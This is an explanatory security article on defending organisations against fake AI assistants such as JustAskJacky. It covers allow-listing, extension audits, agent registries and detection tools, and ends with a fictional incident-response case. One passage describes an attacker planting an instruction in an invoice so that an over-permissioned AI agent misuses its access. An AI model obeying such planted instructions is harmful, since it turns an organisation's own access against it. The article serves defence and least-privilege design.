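Application control is a policy that lets only approved programs run. An administrator can approve a program by its digital fingerprint, its publisher or the folder it is in. Fingerprints are the strictest choice, but every update changes them. Publisher rules still work after updates. Folder rules are the easiest to maintain but are safe only if ordinary users can't save programs in the approved folders.

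Suppose a company allows only software from Microsoft, Adobe and the maker of its accounting system. An employee downloads JustAskJacky, signed in the name of App Interplace LLC. Windows refuses to run the installer because that publisher isn't on the list. Application control doesn't have to recognize malware, so it blocks the program even though the signature is valid and no antivirus engine has detected it. A rule that accepted any signed program would have allowed the installer to run.

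Taking away employees' administrator rights is a weaker measure. It stops many programs from making system-wide changes, but JustAskJacky installs itself in the user's own profile and doesn't need those rights.

Red Canary calls restricting installations the best defense, but also the hardest. This is a professional judgment, since the company gives no figures for how many infections the restrictions prevent, but the way application control works supports it. Unless the employer also supplies safe software, employees who need to convert a PDF must wait for approval, and administrators must handle their requests. An organization can reduce the disruption by first running the policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

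Developers are the hardest group to restrict because they constantly create new programs that aren't on any list. Administrators are also hard to restrict, and one manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that administrators "can install anything". A company that exempts both groups leaves out many of the people fake coding tools are designed to attract.

Application control can also fail when attackers use a program that is already approved. Security Arsenal, a security company, warns that many allow-lists approve Node.js and so don't block malicious scripts that run through it. On a computer that already has JustAskJacky, a rule approving Node.js in any folder could let the backdoor keep running. The InstallFix attack that Trend Micro investigated started with mshta, which comes with Windows, so a rule approving all Microsoft software would have allowed that step. Administrators can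 block such components separately if employees don't need them.

Browser extensions need their own policy because they run inside an approved browser. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* points out that an extension can read and change web pages and intercept what people type into forms. An audit lists the extensions on company computers, who publishes them and what permissions they have. The company can then set its browsers to accept only approved ones. Employees may lose extensions they find useful, and the audit won't cover a personal browser at home. An audit can also become outdated because extensions update themselves, and an update can add data collection.

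Behavioral detection catches some of what these restrictions miss. Security software on each computer records events such as programs starting, new scheduled tasks and network connections, then alerts an analyst to suspicious combinations. Red Canary recommends covering every computer and learning what normal activity looks like, so that unusual activity stands out. It also suggests changing the default program for opening script files, which can stop someone from running a malicious script by double-clicking it. That change wouldn't stop JustAskJacky, because its scheduled task starts Node.js directly.

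The main drawback of behavioral detection is the time analysts spend on false alarms. A company can't avoid this by blocking all scheduled tasks, because administrators rely on them for routine work, as CIS's *Abusing Scheduled Tasks with Living off the Land Attacks* explains. Behavioral detection also works after the program has started. That is often early enough to stop a backdoor that is waiting for commands, but an infostealer may have sent the passwords before an analyst opens the alert.

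### Inventories and permissions for AI agents

Companies also need to know which AI agents they have, including those they approved. *Cyber Pulse* recommends a central registry of all agents that records who owns each one, what systems and data it accesses, and how it behaves. Its checklist tells companies to document each agent's purpose and give it access only to what it needs.

An agent that sorts supplier invoices needs only to read one mailbox and add entries to one list. If it can also read every employee's files and make payments, an attacker who plants an instruction in an invoice could use all that access. Limiting its permissions reduces the possible damage, but somebody has to set them up, and the agent can't help with tasks outside them. If it later needs to pay invoices, the company could require an employee to approve each payment.

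The registry is useful only for agents that somebody enters or discovers. *Cyber Pulse* recommends Agent 365, Microsoft's own product for registering and controlling agents. In a related post, Microsoft recommends its Purview and Defender products for controlling how employees use AI. These products may be convenient for companies that already use Microsoft's security software, but a company can follow the underlying advice with other tools, or with a spreadsheet if it has only a few agents.

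*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes the limits of another Microsoft tool, which searches computers for unapproved agents. The tool looks for a list of named products, including Claude Desktop and ChatGPT Desktop, so it would miss a short script an employee wrote to connect a model to company files. It requires two other Microsoft products, was still in preview, and could block only one of the named agents.

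Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows tool for detecting AI agents. They argue that looking only at behavior doesn't work well because many ordinary developer tools also contact remote services and run commands. Agent Detector therefore first looks for signs that a program is communicating with a known AI service or a local model, then checks whether it also runs commands. It combines this with evidence from installed software and settings files.

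Agent Detector's developers tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Some of the harmless programs behaved exactly like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple behavioral rules wrongly flagged all of these programs. Agent Detector flagged none of them, and it detected every agent in most runs. The test was small and not independent, but the developers also published the detector's failures.

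The detector missed agents that ran only briefly and those inside a Linux system running within Windows. It caught an intermittently connected agent in about one scan out of three. If such an agent runs all day, eight hourly scans would find it about 96% of the time, assuming each scan has an independent one-in-three chance.

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice but doesn't block the agent. The notice returns at every scan until the agent is gone. The tool also records that the user accepted the notice, though Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this doesn't prove the user read it. Microsoft's tool works silently. A notice at least gives employees a chance to explain what they need, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them stop using unapproved agents.

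Neither tool for discovering shadow AI is likely to find JustAskJacky, a fake AI assistant. It isn't on Microsoft's list of products, and it gets its answers from the attackers' own server, so the laptop doesn't need to contact a known AI service. An ordinary inventory of installed programs, which Bradshaw recommended, has a better chance of finding it.

It is uncertain how urgently organizations need to search for unapproved agents. The Australian managers reported no evidence of such agents, only people using chatbots. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 development environments and found MCP servers, which let AI agents use other tools, on the computers of 50.8% of developers. Senior managers may not know what developers install, and some of those developers probably had permission to install the servers.

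### An unapproved assistant on one laptop

The following case is fictional, but its details are based on JustAskJacky. A manufacturer's monthly software inventory lists AskMarlow, an AI assistant that nobody has approved, on one laptop. The laptop belongs to a buyer in the purchasing department, who says the assistant came from an advertisement three weeks ago and has been useful for writing emails.

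**Discovery.** The program may be harmless, so an analyst examines it first. Its signature names an unfamiliar publisher with no obvious connection to AI. The program's folder in the buyer's profile contains a copy of Node.js and a script with a 36-character name, and a scheduled task runs the script several times a day. There is no good reason for an email assistant to be set up this way. The analyst doesn't uninstall the program yet, because that could destroy evidence and might leave the backdoor running.

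**Isolation.** The analyst uses the company's security software to cut the laptop off from everything except the security team. The attackers can no longer send commands or use the laptop to reach other computers. The laptop stays switched on, because a shutdown would erase any traces of the attackers' commands in memory. Without this software, somebody could turn off the Wi-Fi and unplug the network cable. The buyer gets a spare laptop. Nobody reprimands them, because employees who expect punishment may hide the next suspicious program.

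**Checking for persistence.** The analyst copies the installer, the script, the task's settings and the contents of memory. Network records show that the laptop contacted the same random-looking domain throughout the three weeks. The attackers could have used that time to add another way back in, so the analyst also checks startup folders, services, browser extensions and the settings of any AI coding tools. Microsoft has described malware called Tarrask that hides its scheduled tasks from the normal list, so the analyst compares that list with the security software's records.

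Erasing the laptop and reinstalling Windows is safer than just deleting the files and the task, because the analyst can't recover every command the attackers sent or be sure of finding everything they changed. For one computer, it's probably quicker too. If the company cleans the laptop instead, it should watch for the task to return. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), in advice about different malware, suggests watching for at least 72 hours.

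**Resetting credentials.** The company can't rule out that the attackers took passwords, and resetting them takes little effort. The buyer uses the spare laptop to change passwords, because anything typed on the infected one could go straight to the attackers. The analyst also ends all the buyer's active sessions, since a stolen session may keep working after the password changes. The reset has to include passwords saved in the browser, accounts on suppliers' websites and any personal accounts the buyer used on the infected laptop.

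The analyst then checks the accounts' login records for the past three weeks. A login from an unfamiliar country, or a new rule that forwards the buyer's email, would mean the attackers had reached beyond the one laptop, and the company might need outside responders such as DART.

**Searching other machines.** The analyst searches every company computer for AskMarlow's fingerprint and finds nothing. But the same backdoor might be present under another name, so the analyst also searches for connections to the same domain, the publisher's name and any copy of Node.js running a script from a user's profile. MCNC (2025), an American nonprofit network operator, has published a similar search that lists Node.js detections, the location of each script and whether a scheduled task is involved.

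This search returns 14 computers. Twelve belong to developers who use Node.js for their work, and the analyst has to check each one. The other two are in the maintenance department, where employees installed a program for reading equipment manuals. The program's backdoor uses a different domain but the same kind of script and task. The analyst isolates both computers and repeats the earlier steps.

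The company blocks both domains and reports the certificates to the authorities that issued them. It also gives the buyer an approved writing assistant and the maintenance staff a shared folder of equipment manuals, so they don't have to search for replacements.
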